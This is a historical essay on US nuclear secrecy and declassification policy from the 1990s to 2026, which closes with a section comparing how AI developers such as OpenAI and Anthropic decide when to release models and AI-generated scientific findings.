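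The main recommendation in the National Academies' *Summary of Recommendations* was to build "high fences around narrow areas". The Department would protect a smaller body of information more strictly and open most of the rest. Narrower rules would leave more money and attention for the real secrets, and staff would take classification markings more seriously if they no longer appeared on trivial papers.

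The committee also saw that the end of the Cold War had made some old secrets more important. The Soviet Union had not needed a primitive American weapon design because it had better ones, but a new nuclear state or a terrorist group might find a simple design easier to copy than a modern one.

The committee rejected bulk declassification, in which officials release whole collections after checking a sample, because dangerous papers could go unnoticed. It suggested that the Department use artificial intelligence to sort documents by how likely they were to contain secrets, so that reviewers could start with the safest. Congress had already funded research on such tools in 1994, with the aim of having a computer do the first of the two reviews that every document then needed.

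### The policy review of 1995 to 1997

Under Secretary Charles Curtis commissioned the Fundamental Classification Policy Review in February 1995 to decide which facts the Department of Energy should protect. The Department's *Appendix A to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) reprints his letter commissioning it. He called it the first top-to-bottom review since the Tolman Committee. Albert Narath, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, led about 50 experts in seven working groups. They had to consider thousands of topics in about 50 headquarters classification guides and 800 local ones.

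The groups divided the headquarters guides among themselves and judged the topics against a set of draft principles. All the members had security clearances because they could not discuss what should stay secret without knowing the classified information. Everyone else could comment only in writing or at public meetings in Washington and Oakland. The group published a draft in February 1996 and finished in January 1997, and an unclassified version came out that December.

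In the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), the reviewers asked how well secrecy could protect different kinds of information. They borrowed three categories from Quist:

- Subjective information records human decisions, such as a war plan or a shipping date. A rival can steal it but cannot work it out in a laboratory, so a government can keep it secret if it guards it well.
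- Objective information describes nature. Any capable scientist can discover it, and secrecy only buys time.
- Technical information, about how to make something, falls in between. A rival may miss the American method for years, or quickly find a different one that works as well.

The 1945 benchmark of 15 scientists in a college laboratory was a test for objective information. It is of little use for a stockpile figure, which no experiment can reveal, or for a manufacturing process with several possible solutions.

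The results were more cautious than the word "openness" suggests.

| Proposal | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 62 | Hazardous materials in particular weapons; production figures for dismantled weapon types; the Army's old power reactors |
| Keep secret | Not counted | Weapon design details; most data from nuclear tests; the tritium stockpile |
| Protect more strongly | 137 | The most sensitive design information; safeguards against unauthorised use of a weapon |

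Narath's group wanted to tighten control over more than twice as many topics as it wanted to release. The comparison is a little unfair, since some topics cover far more records than others. Under the old rules, even the fact that a site handled a certain material could be secret, and declassifying one such fact could allow the release of thousands of waste records. In a parallel review of about 600 topics, the Navy's reactor officials proposed to declassify or downgrade only 21.

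Other counts of the recommendations are higher. The Department's advisory panel mentioned more than 100 technical areas for declassification, and Weeks mentioned more than 300 policy changes in a March 1998 article, *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?* They were probably counting different things. In December 1997 the Energy and Defense Departments finally agreed to declassify about 70 areas, but even those had to wait until officials had rewritten the guides.

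### Two ways to set the burden of proof

Narath's group and the National Research Council both wanted less secrecy, but they would have disagreed about whether to classify some information. The Council's committee wanted officials to classify information only if the damage from disclosure clearly outweighed the public benefit. Narath's group proposed that classification rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason", so nobody would have to show that a release was useful.

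Narath's rule makes harmless information easier to release, because a historian need not explain why anyone should care about an old file. It is stricter about information that is both risky and useful, since an official who can identify a real risk has a reason to classify it, however much the public would gain. Narath's group made an exception for health, safety and the environment, where the security need had to clearly outweigh the public's need to know. On weapons, it advised reviewers to "err on the side of protection". The Council's balancing test handles mixed cases better in principle, but Narath's rule is easier to check, because an official has to name one risk and does not have to put a value on public debate.

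The two groups agreed about the "born secret" rule. Narath's group proposed changing the legal definition of Restricted Data from "all data" on certain subjects to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy", so that nothing would be secret until an official decided it should be. This change required Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act, which it had not done by the end of 1997.

Narath's group also asked for the power to reclassify facts after their release. It argued that officials were timid about declassifying because they could not correct a mistake. Its example was uranium processing, where the government had released almost everything and now had doubts about releasing some of it. Reclassification would be of little use against anyone who had already read the published facts.

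### Pages, staff and money

The Department reviewed about 6.2 million pages in the 1996 financial year and found that 3.5 million could be made public. From 1994 to 1996 it handled more than 11 million pages and created about 2.6 million new classified pages. This reversed the earlier pattern of secret files growing every year.

But at 6.2 million pages a year, a backlog of 280 million would take about 45 years to clear. Weeks reported an even worse figure for historical records. Of the about 132 million pages that were more than 25 years old and eligible for priority review, the Department had declassified 1.6 million, or just over 1%, by January 1997.

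O'Leary had hoped to increase the declassification staff from about 130 to more than 300, but budget cuts prevented it. Weeks put the number in 1998 at 87, while the Belfer Center lecture gives about 165, perhaps because it counts contractors differently. Even the higher figure is only about half of O'Leary's goal. The programme also saved little money at first, since the department still spent about $96 million on classification in 1996. Weeks gave no new average time for answering Freedom of Information requests, so it is unclear whether O'Leary kept her promise of three months. One scholar told Weeks that success depended heavily on which site received the request.

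The Openness Advisory Panel's *Responsible Openness* (August 1997) helps to explain the slow progress. O'Leary had created the panel, chaired by the Washington lawyer Richard Meserve, to advise the Department. The panel praised the "very significant strides" of recent years but found that the Department did not know what it owned. It compared the Department's inventory to that of a grocer who knows there are 10,000 cans of soup in the shop but cannot find a particular one. The Department held roughly 6.75 billion pages, under 5% of them classified.

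Declassification review proved slow and expensive at Rocky Flats, where people were suing over radioactive releases. In December 1995 the Department estimated that the plaintiffs' request for documents would require a review of 11,000 pages. By February the estimate was 670,000, and a contractor had also found 1,500 reels of microfilm. The Department missed its deadline, and the judge held it in contempt. It doubled the local declassification staff to 28 and spent millions of dollars. The plaintiffs eventually agreed that the small part of the material it could release was of little use to them.

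Headquarters could order a review, but each site had to pay for it from its own budget, and most had not found the money to begin in earnest. The panel wanted the Department to fund the work properly, write it into contracts and prioritise papers by public demand. It also urged the Department to act on Narath's recommendations, though Narath was a member of the panel, so this endorsement was not entirely independent.

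Peña responded in December 1997 by turning much of the policy into a federal regulation. The regulation required regular reviews of Restricted Data documents and barred officials from classifying information that dealt only with health, safety or the environment. The Department said it wanted to make the policy hard to abandon, since a later Secretary would have to consult the public before changing it.

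### Did people trust the Department more?

The best evidence on public trust comes from groups that dealt with the Department regularly. Early in 1997, a coalition of organisations from communities near the weapons plants gave the Department a B+ for reducing secrecy. A federal commission on secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Moynihan, learned that an environmental group had put off a lawsuit to give the Department time to fix its problems.

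A less patient coalition of 39 environmental and arms control organisations sued over the Department's plans for maintaining the arsenal, even though the Department had published a great deal about those plans and held many public meetings. Openness did not make people agree with the policy. The Belfer Center lecture cites no repeat of the 1992 survey, so the effect on the wider public is unknown.

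The Department also continued to withhold some historical records. In September 1997 it refused a request from Congress to release the full journals of Glenn Seaborg, who had waited five years to publish his discovery of plutonium and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials had cleared the journals when he left office, then seized them in the 1980s and cut about 1,000 passages.

The programme had a clearer effect in Moscow. O'Leary had asked her Russian counterpart, Viktor Mikhailov, to match the American list of nuclear tests, and in July 1996 he gave her a list of all 715 Soviet ones. His foreword cited the American publication and called the two lists "symmetric". The Department's guide also linked the programme to openness elsewhere, including Taiwan's release of Chiang Kai-shek's archives, which is much harder to credit to O'Leary.

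### The critics

The strongest attack came from Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, who said early in 1997 that O'Leary's releases had given hostile countries "undesirable insights into designs, developmental experiences and vulnerabilities" of American weapons. Other conservatives in Congress complained that she had filled the Department with anti-nuclear activists. Some allies were also uneasy, including Britain and France, according to the advisory panel.

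Defenders pointed to the weapons scientists who supported her, including Teller, Bethe and Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Teller's support carries the most weight because few people had argued harder for a strong nuclear arsenal, though he had also been lobbying for the fusion release. None of this is a study of the damage, but in his statement, as quoted in the lecture, Kyl does not identify any harmful disclosure. The largest releases concerned how many tests there had been and how much material existed, not how to build anything. The reactor-grade plutonium test is harder to judge. A would-be bomb-maker could learn something from it, but it also gave governments a reason to guard the plutonium from civilian power stations.

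Iraq is better evidence for the critics' general worry. In June 1991 international inspectors there chased and photographed a convoy of trucks carrying huge magnets. Iraq had been building calutrons, the electromagnetic separators that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. American experts considered the method obsolete and had expected a new nuclear state to choose something more efficient. Iraqi engineers preferred calutrons because they could make the parts themselves. When some of their improvements failed, they went back to the original American design.

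The United States had declassified that process long before O'Leary took office, and Smyth had devoted nineteen pages to it, so Iraq's case is not evidence against her programme. But it shows that an old technology can still help a country that is starting from nothing, and Narath's group made this one of its principles. Congress was less willing to rely on the Department's judgement. In the defence law for 1996, it required reviewers to check ordinary defence records for nuclear secrets before releasing them, and after 1998 it went much further.

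## 1998 to 2026: renewed review, withdrawn records and changing disclosure

The 1996 defence law dealt with the Department of Energy's documents. The State Department and the armed forces also held papers about nuclear weapons, and they were opening old files in bulk. In April 1995 Clinton had signed Executive Order 12958, which gave agencies until the end of 1999 to declassify historical records at least 25 years old. It exempted a few kinds of record, such as those on intelligence sources and current war plans.

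The order could not release Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, because neither ever becomes public automatically. But a diplomatic file about a foreign base might include one page on the warheads stored there, and a reviewer with a deadline and no nuclear training could easily miss it. In *Declassification in Reverse*, the historian Matthew Aid writes that Department of Energy officials began to worry about "unmarked" nuclear information in State Department and other files at the National Archives.

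In its first report to Congress on mistaken releases, the Department of Energy (1999) described five groups of records that other agencies had released. In three of them, reviewers had released the nuclear papers despite correct markings, so missing labels were not the only cause. Agencies had opened two of the file series before Clinton's order took effect, so the rush to meet his deadline cannot explain those releases.

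### The laws of 1998 and 1999

The Kyl-Lott Amendment became law on 17 October 1998 as a section of the annual defence act. Its sponsors were Trent Lott and Jon Kyl, the senator who had attacked O'Leary's releases. It remains in the U.S. Code, with small changes, as *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*. An agency may not declassify a record under the order until it has checked every page for nuclear secrets, unless the record is "highly unlikely" to contain any. The Secretary of Energy and the head of the National Archives set the criteria for that exception in a joint plan. If a reviewer finds nuclear information, the agency cannot release the record without the Secretary's approval.

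A second law in 1999 extended the plan to records that agencies had already declassified. When the Department sent Congress the extended plan in April 2000, the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the plan would "dramatically reduce or eliminate" automatic declassification.

In March 1999, between the two laws, newspapers named Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, as a suspect in the theft of warhead secrets by China. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets, but several investigations criticised the Department's security. The scandal broke too late to explain the first law, but it probably helped the second.

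The Department of Energy's declassification programme continued, although Aid writes that Bill Richardson, by then Secretary of Energy, responded by halting it. According to the Department's *Office of Nuclear and National Security Information Weekly Report* (2001), staff reviewed 82,500 pages of the Department's own historical records in about a month at the end of 2000, nearly twice their target. They had also declassified 11 more facts since December 1999. The work had slowed and changed direction, however, and the Department had 44 reviewers at the National Archives checking what other agencies had released.

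### What the reviewers found

The first report covered about 948,000 pages. About 14,890 of them were in documents containing nuclear secrets, though many of those pages were probably harmless in themselves. The auditors had also blocked about 2,250 documents that other agencies were about to release.

Later reports counted the classified pages separately. The table gives seven of the 25 reports that the Department had issued by May 2007.

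| Report | Pages examined | Restricted Data pages | Formerly Restricted Data pages | Classified pages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, December 1999 | 52 million | – | – | about 40, or 1 in 1.3 million |
| Third, May 2001 | 100 million | 80 | 760 | 840, or 1 in 119,000 |
| Twelfth, August 2003 | 1.28 million | 96 | 478 | 574, or 1 in 2,200 |
| Thirteenth, November 2003 | 1.27 million | 84 | 91 | 175, or 1 in 7,300 |
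| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2.59 million | – | – | 9, or 1 in 288,000 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,000 | – | – | 736, or 1 in 630 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4.03 million | 339 | 854 | 1,193, or 1 in 3,400 |

Reviewers did not always read the pages they counted as "examined". They surveyed most collections by sampling boxes, and audited the suspicious ones page by page. By January 2001 they had surveyed collections totalling 134 million pages but had looked at only 63 million of them. The totals in the early reports are close to the size of whole collections, so they probably include many pages that nobody looked at, which would make the early error rates appear lower than they were.

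The rates also vary widely because the secrets were clustered. All 515 documents in the twenty-fifth report came from a handful of State Department and Army file series. In July 2006, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* cited the nine pages in the twenty-first report and argued that the Department was pursuing "absolute risk avoidance". To secure those nine pages, the Department withdrew seven reels of microfilm containing 2,100 harmless pages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*. The criticism was reasonable for that collection, but the next report listed 736 classified pages in a much smaller one, so stopping the whole review because of one good result would have been a mistake.

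In *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, a National Security Archive collection, William Burr (2006) added up the programme's results that summer. The Department had covered just over 200 million pages at a cost of $22 million and had withdrawn 6,640 pages, or $3,313 for each page withdrawn. Finding a single document cost almost $8,000. These figures exclude other agencies' spending on their own reviews.

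Whether that was good value depends on what the pages contained. Most of the withdrawn material was Formerly Restricted Data, such as the places where the Army had kept weapons in the 1950s. The Restricted Data was more serious because it included details of early weapon designs, which the National Research Council had worried about in 1995. In its third report (2001), the Department of Energy added that an official document is more useful to a new nuclear state than a rumour. Burr accepted that retrieving design information was "understandable", but doubted that an adversary would have found it among so many papers. He thought better guidelines would have let reviewers concentrate on it and leave most of the old deployment records alone.

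### Taking back what people have read

The case for withdrawing a paper is strongest when nobody has copied it, and many of these documents may never have been copied. The 25 documents in the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) had been open to the public for between one and four years, but the Department had no direct evidence that a researcher had obtained and used the secrets in them. In its first report, the Department found compelling evidence of this in only one case, which concerned weapons stationed in a foreign country in the early 1950s rather than how to build them.

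This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators can notice a historian who cites a document, but a foreign agent who photographed the same page would have had no reason to tell anyone. By 2001, three of the withdrawn documents were also on the Internet, and removing the paper originals did not affect those copies.

Withdrawing a record cannot make information secret again once it is in print. In 1971 Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, gave Congress a public report with charts of American missile numbers. In 2006 Pentagon reviewers blacked out the same charts in a historical study, although the charts were marked unclassified. The missing numbers, 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titan IIs and 656 missiles on submarines, could still be looked up in a good library. Burr published the blacked-out and original pages together in August, newspapers covered the story, and the Pentagon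 restored the charts in September. The reviewers had repeated the mistake of 1945, when Groves cut a sentence about Hanford from one edition of the Smyth Report while other copies still had it.

At a closed meeting in 2003, a CIA representative told State Department historians that formally reclassifying published documents "might draw attention" to them. The CIA and several other agencies were then taking part in a separate programme to find papers that the State Department and others had released without consulting them. Congress had not authorised this work, and the agreement governing it was secret. Aid discovered the withdrawals late in 2005, when he asked for boxes that were no longer on the shelves.

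By then the agencies had removed about 9,500 documents, or 55,500 pages, more than eight times the number of pages in the Department of Energy's nuclear review. Most of the documents concerned military or intelligence matters. Aid listed 15 examples and found that eight were already in official published histories or a CIA database. In one, the head of the CIA complained to the State Department about bad publicity over the agency's failure to predict riots in Bogotá in 1948. Clinton's order forbade officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, and this withdrawal seems to have served no other purpose.

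The secrecy around withdrawals has since lessened. The National Archives now publishes a list of formal withdrawals, and its *FY 2025 Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access* shows none for the last three months of 2024.

### Publishing the size of the stockpile

The size of the American nuclear stockpile changes every year, so officials can keep new totals secret without having to recover the old ones. O'Leary had released the totals up to 1961. In December 2000 the Pentagon wrote to the Department of Energy to oppose declassifying stockpile information, according to a list kept by the Project on Government Secrecy. The stockpile total is Formerly Restricted Data, so the Pentagon's objection was enough to stop a release.

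The Obama administration published the current figure in May 2010, 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. A Pentagon official said that openness would help efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to negotiate further arms control after the New START treaty with Russia. The government kept publishing annual totals, and in 2018 the Trump administration released the figure for September 2017, which was 3,822 warheads.

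In 2019 the Trump administration refused to release the size of the nuclear stockpile for 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* reported that the Pentagon objected to publication but the Department of Energy did not. The refusal letter gave no reason. An official who spoke anonymously said that publishing the number "has not led to greater openness by Russia", and that the Pentagon also wanted more openness from China. When the Federation asked for the 2020 figure, the administration replied only that it could not declassify the information "at this time" (Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*). The Washington Times (2021) later reported that the motive was to protect efforts to deter nuclear-armed adversaries.

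The Biden administration resumed publishing the size of the U.S. nuclear stockpile in October 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, issued a fact sheet with totals up to September 2020, when there were 3,750 in the stockpile. The fact sheet, *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), said that openness about stockpiles was important to nonproliferation and disarmament, including commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

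In 2022 the same administration again stopped releasing new totals. That August, Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave a treaty conference only the percentage reduction since 1967. In 2023 the government twice refused requests for newer figures "at this time". The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggests that the change was probably a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials did not give this reason, and went on praising transparency abroad. On 6 June 2023, the day of the second refusal, an American ambassador addressed a special session on nuclear transparency in Geneva and had to use figures from 2020.

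In 2024 the NNSA published a total of 3,748 warheads for September 2023 and gave the same reason as in 2021. That is still the latest figure on its public page. Newer figures have to come from outside estimates. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 3,700 in February 2026.

These estimates have been close to the official figures. The Federation's analysts estimated 5,200 warheads before the government announced 5,113, and 4,650 for a year when the true number was 4,804. In 2024 they were off by only 40, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, so withholding the total hid little about the size of the arsenal.

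Secrecy did hide small changes in the US nuclear stockpile. When publication resumed in 2021, the figures showed that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019 (Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*). No outside estimate was precise enough to detect that increase. It may have come from a new low-yield warhead, which was publicly controversial at the time. While the number was secret, officials could not discuss it in public and voters could not ask them to explain it.

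The official reasons for publishing the size of the nuclear stockpile also make the policy easy to reverse. The Obama and Biden administrations justified publication partly by its effect on other countries, so an official who accepts that reasoning can conclude that publication has failed if Russia and China do not respond. The argument that Americans should know how many nuclear weapons their country has does not depend on how other countries respond.

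### The current regulation

As Peña had intended, the Department of Energy had to consult the public before changing his 1997 regulation, part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It proposed a revision in April 2018, took comments and published the final version that December as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The revision took effect on 22 January 2019, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019).

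Much of the revision is housekeeping, and people can still challenge a classification decision or propose that the Department declassify something. But officials removed several parts of the 1997 system:

- They dropped the Openness Advisory Panel, which a Secretary had abolished in 2006.
- They ended an annual report on classification, for which the Department had received one request in 21 years.
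- They no longer require a separate written justification when the Director of Classification departs from the regulation's presumptions about what should be open or secret.

The first two had little practical effect by then. The third matters more because a written justification would give an outsider something specific to dispute. The Department considered the justification unnecessary because the Director already has to apply the regulation's criteria.

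The revision also added rules for Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, a category for intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. Such information may match an American secret, so it never becomes public automatically. Officials explained how government employees can do damage by commenting on possible secrets in the "open literature", their new term for what the 1997 regulation called the public domain. They had seen in the *Progressive* case how an official reaction could confirm a published guess.

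Narath's group had wanted the power to reclassify facts after release. In 2011 the Department asked Congress to let it return information to the Restricted Data category, and Congress later allowed this for information in the Formerly Restricted Data and foreign categories. Information in both categories is still classified, so the change strengthens the protection of existing secrets but does not let the Department reclassify facts that are already public.

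The Kyl-Lott review is also still in force. In 2008 Congress replaced the quarterly reports on mistaken releases with a report every two years (U.S. Code). In December 2025 it moved the law to another part of the code, along with the older rule on the Department's own papers, now the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025). Neither change relaxed the page-by-page requirement.

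### The backlog

Checking for nuclear secrets held up the release of records on many other subjects. Early in the Obama administration, nearly all the records in the Navy's archive from the 1960s onwards were closed to researchers during the Navy's review. Burr and another historian asked the Navy to prioritize files that researchers wanted, as the National Archives had done. The Navy refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Archival Access Stymie Historical Research*.

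By 2012 the National Declassification Center, a new office at the National Archives, was struggling to meet a presidential target for clearing old records. It blamed the delay mainly on agencies that had not done the nuclear check properly the first time. Unredacted's *Declassification-as-Usual Mindset Responsible for the National Declassification Center's Languid Pace* (2012) put more of the blame on the habit of sending each document through several reviews. Both explanations could be right, since someone has to review a document again if its nuclear check was missed.

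Reviewers could work quickly when a request mattered to their superiors. In January 2001, eight of them cleared about 5,000 pages for the incoming Bush administration in a few hours. By contrast, one State Department memo on the strategic balance was released from the Johnson presidential library only after seven years, with the missile numbers blacked out.

On 14 August 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it was closing all Freedom of Information Act requests from before a cut-off date. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close Agency Scope Letters Undermine Rights FOIA Requesters* (2026) called this unprecedented. The closures shorten the separate queue for public requests without anyone reviewing the requested records. The Department of Energy's *DOE Chief FOIA Officer Report 2026* (2026) describes a more generous standard for the requests the Department does process.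 Staff who want to withhold information must explain what harm its release would cause, and if nobody can identify any, the Department releases it.

### Could software do the checking?

The 1998 law required officials to consider "automated declassification technologies", and the Department was already developing some. In January 2001 its staff sent Sandia National Laboratories an updated detection program for the second round of testing of a Review Assistance System. The program compared documents with stored knowledge about classified topics, and this round concentrated on thermonuclear weapons. The weekly report that mentions the test gives no error rate, so it does not show whether the program worked.

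The human review gives an idea of how accurate such a program would have to be. If a program had read all 204 million pages, including the 6,640 that people withdrew, and had wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have had about two million false alarms to check, or roughly 300 for every classified page. If it had also missed 1% of the classified pages, 66 of them would have remained publicly available.

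People could still have skipped more than 200 million pages. Human reviewers had originally missed far more than 66 pages, but even 66 would violate a policy of accepting no mistakes, and Congress would have to decide whether it could tolerate that many.

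## 2019 to 2026: how AI developers and governments time the release of sensitive findings

Developers of artificial intelligence mostly decide for themselves when to publish what they or their models discover, whereas reviewers of American nuclear records follow a statute, written guides and a government department's instructions on what to withhold. The AI field has a strong tradition of openness, and the best-known early exception was OpenAI's GPT-2, a program that wrote text.

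### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that OpenAI feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. OpenAI therefore released the weights of only the smallest of the model's four versions, though it published its research paper at once. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and nobody can run a model without them. The smallest version had 124 million. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

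OpenAI called this a "staged release" and "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that some researchers supported the decision, while others thought it was futile or a way to create hype.

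Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was taking several months. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which is consistent both with the delay having worked and with there never having been much danger.

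The students succeeded because OpenAI had already published the method. The Smyth Report also told readers which methods worked, but they still needed uranium and factories to use them. Anyone copying GPT-2 needed only computing time and a large collection of text.

OpenAI was staging the release of a model, and developers still do this. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* tied the release of another model to stronger safeguards, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but it can't take back a finding, such as a proof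 or a chemical process, once people have read it.

### A hundred results without details

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced this that day in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, but gave no details of the other problems. It explained that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians, who were discussing how best to inform their field and help it adapt.

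OpenAI's withholding of the proofs is the clearest public case of a laboratory holding back scientific results made by AI, but the company did not say it withheld them because they were dangerous. No laboratory appears to have announced that it was withholding such a result for safety reasons, though a laboratory that did withhold one might well have kept quiet about it.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. One of its nine members, Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. AGMAI is more independent than the Tolman Committee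 was, but it cannot make a company do anything.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on private models that other researchers cannot use, and to release responsibly any significant results they produced anyway. Authors in mathematics normally understand their own argument, check it and answer for it, but someone who prompts an AI model may be unable to do any of these things. The mathematicians worried about losing human understanding, a loss the Army's reviewers never had to consider because people had written every paper they reviewed.

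OpenAI published a broad range of results on 6 October. As described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it put the papers in a public repository, with versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It also included ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had attempted. The average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product. OpenAI kept the model itself private and said it was working to release it responsibly.

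### Eight days in October

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), describes the next release, which was faster. On 18 October, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company had a Lean version of the proof the next day and then contacted outside experts. It published the proof and two other results on 26 October.

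In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results, and they advised a different approach for each:

- On the wave problem, they recommended publishing the model's proof directly, as OpenAI had done on 6 October.
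- The model had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Hundreds of papers depended on it. OpenAI asked three specialists to lead the work of checking and explaining the disproof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis.
- The third result was a rigorous mathematical construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Experts, among them a Nobel laureate in physics, were reviewing it.

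Formally checking the wave proof took one day, and OpenAI spent much of the rest of the week consulting people. In 1945, some of the Smyth Report's reviewers had only hours with the manuscript and could check it only by reading it. Lean has made it much quicker to check whether a proof is correct, but it cannot be used to judge whether publishing the proof would do harm.

OpenAI promised to act on feedback and keep updating its standards, but that promise did not specify what it would withhold. Google had come closer to a written test in 2019. In a statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, it said that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it, and considered the scale of benefits and risks, how unusual the work was, and what could be done to limit misuse. The Tolman Committee used similar considerations and, like Google, gave them no fixed weights.

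Laboratories also have commercial reasons to withhold findings. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that patent systems have been reluctant to accept an AI as an inventor. A company that cannot patent a discovery may keep it as a trade secret. They are thinking mainly of fields such as drug development, where testing an idea costs far more than coming up with it.

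### Conclusions without the evidence

On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a finding on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

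METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic's own capabilities index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

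METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The terms of access gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike readers of Smyth's chapter on gaseous diffusion, METR's readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. But they cannot judge the evidence for themselves. This matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

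Anthropic's reason for redacting is also hard to assess from outside, because keeping research methods from rivals protects the company's lead and may also slow a dangerous race. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and they wanted established institutions to govern such decisions. METR could report that Anthropic had made redactions but could not overrule them.

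METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

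METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but added that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. The sentence Anthropic published gave its best estimate fairly but left out its doubt, much as Smyth had left out the trouble at Hanford. Smyth's readers had to wait for historians to fill the gap, while Anthropic's waited only about three months because someone outside the company had seen both the public and nonpublic versions.

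### Could an AI system's answer be born secret?

The legal definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information, and the Department of Energy has already applied it to private work. Read literally, the definition also covers an accurate nuclear weapon design produced by a private company's AI model, though no court has ruled on this.

Enforcement would be awkward because the criminal penalties depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe. Prosecutors would have to charge the user or the company, and both might not know whether the model's answer was right. An official with a clearance could tell them, but doing so would confirm a secret, as happened in the *Progressive* case.

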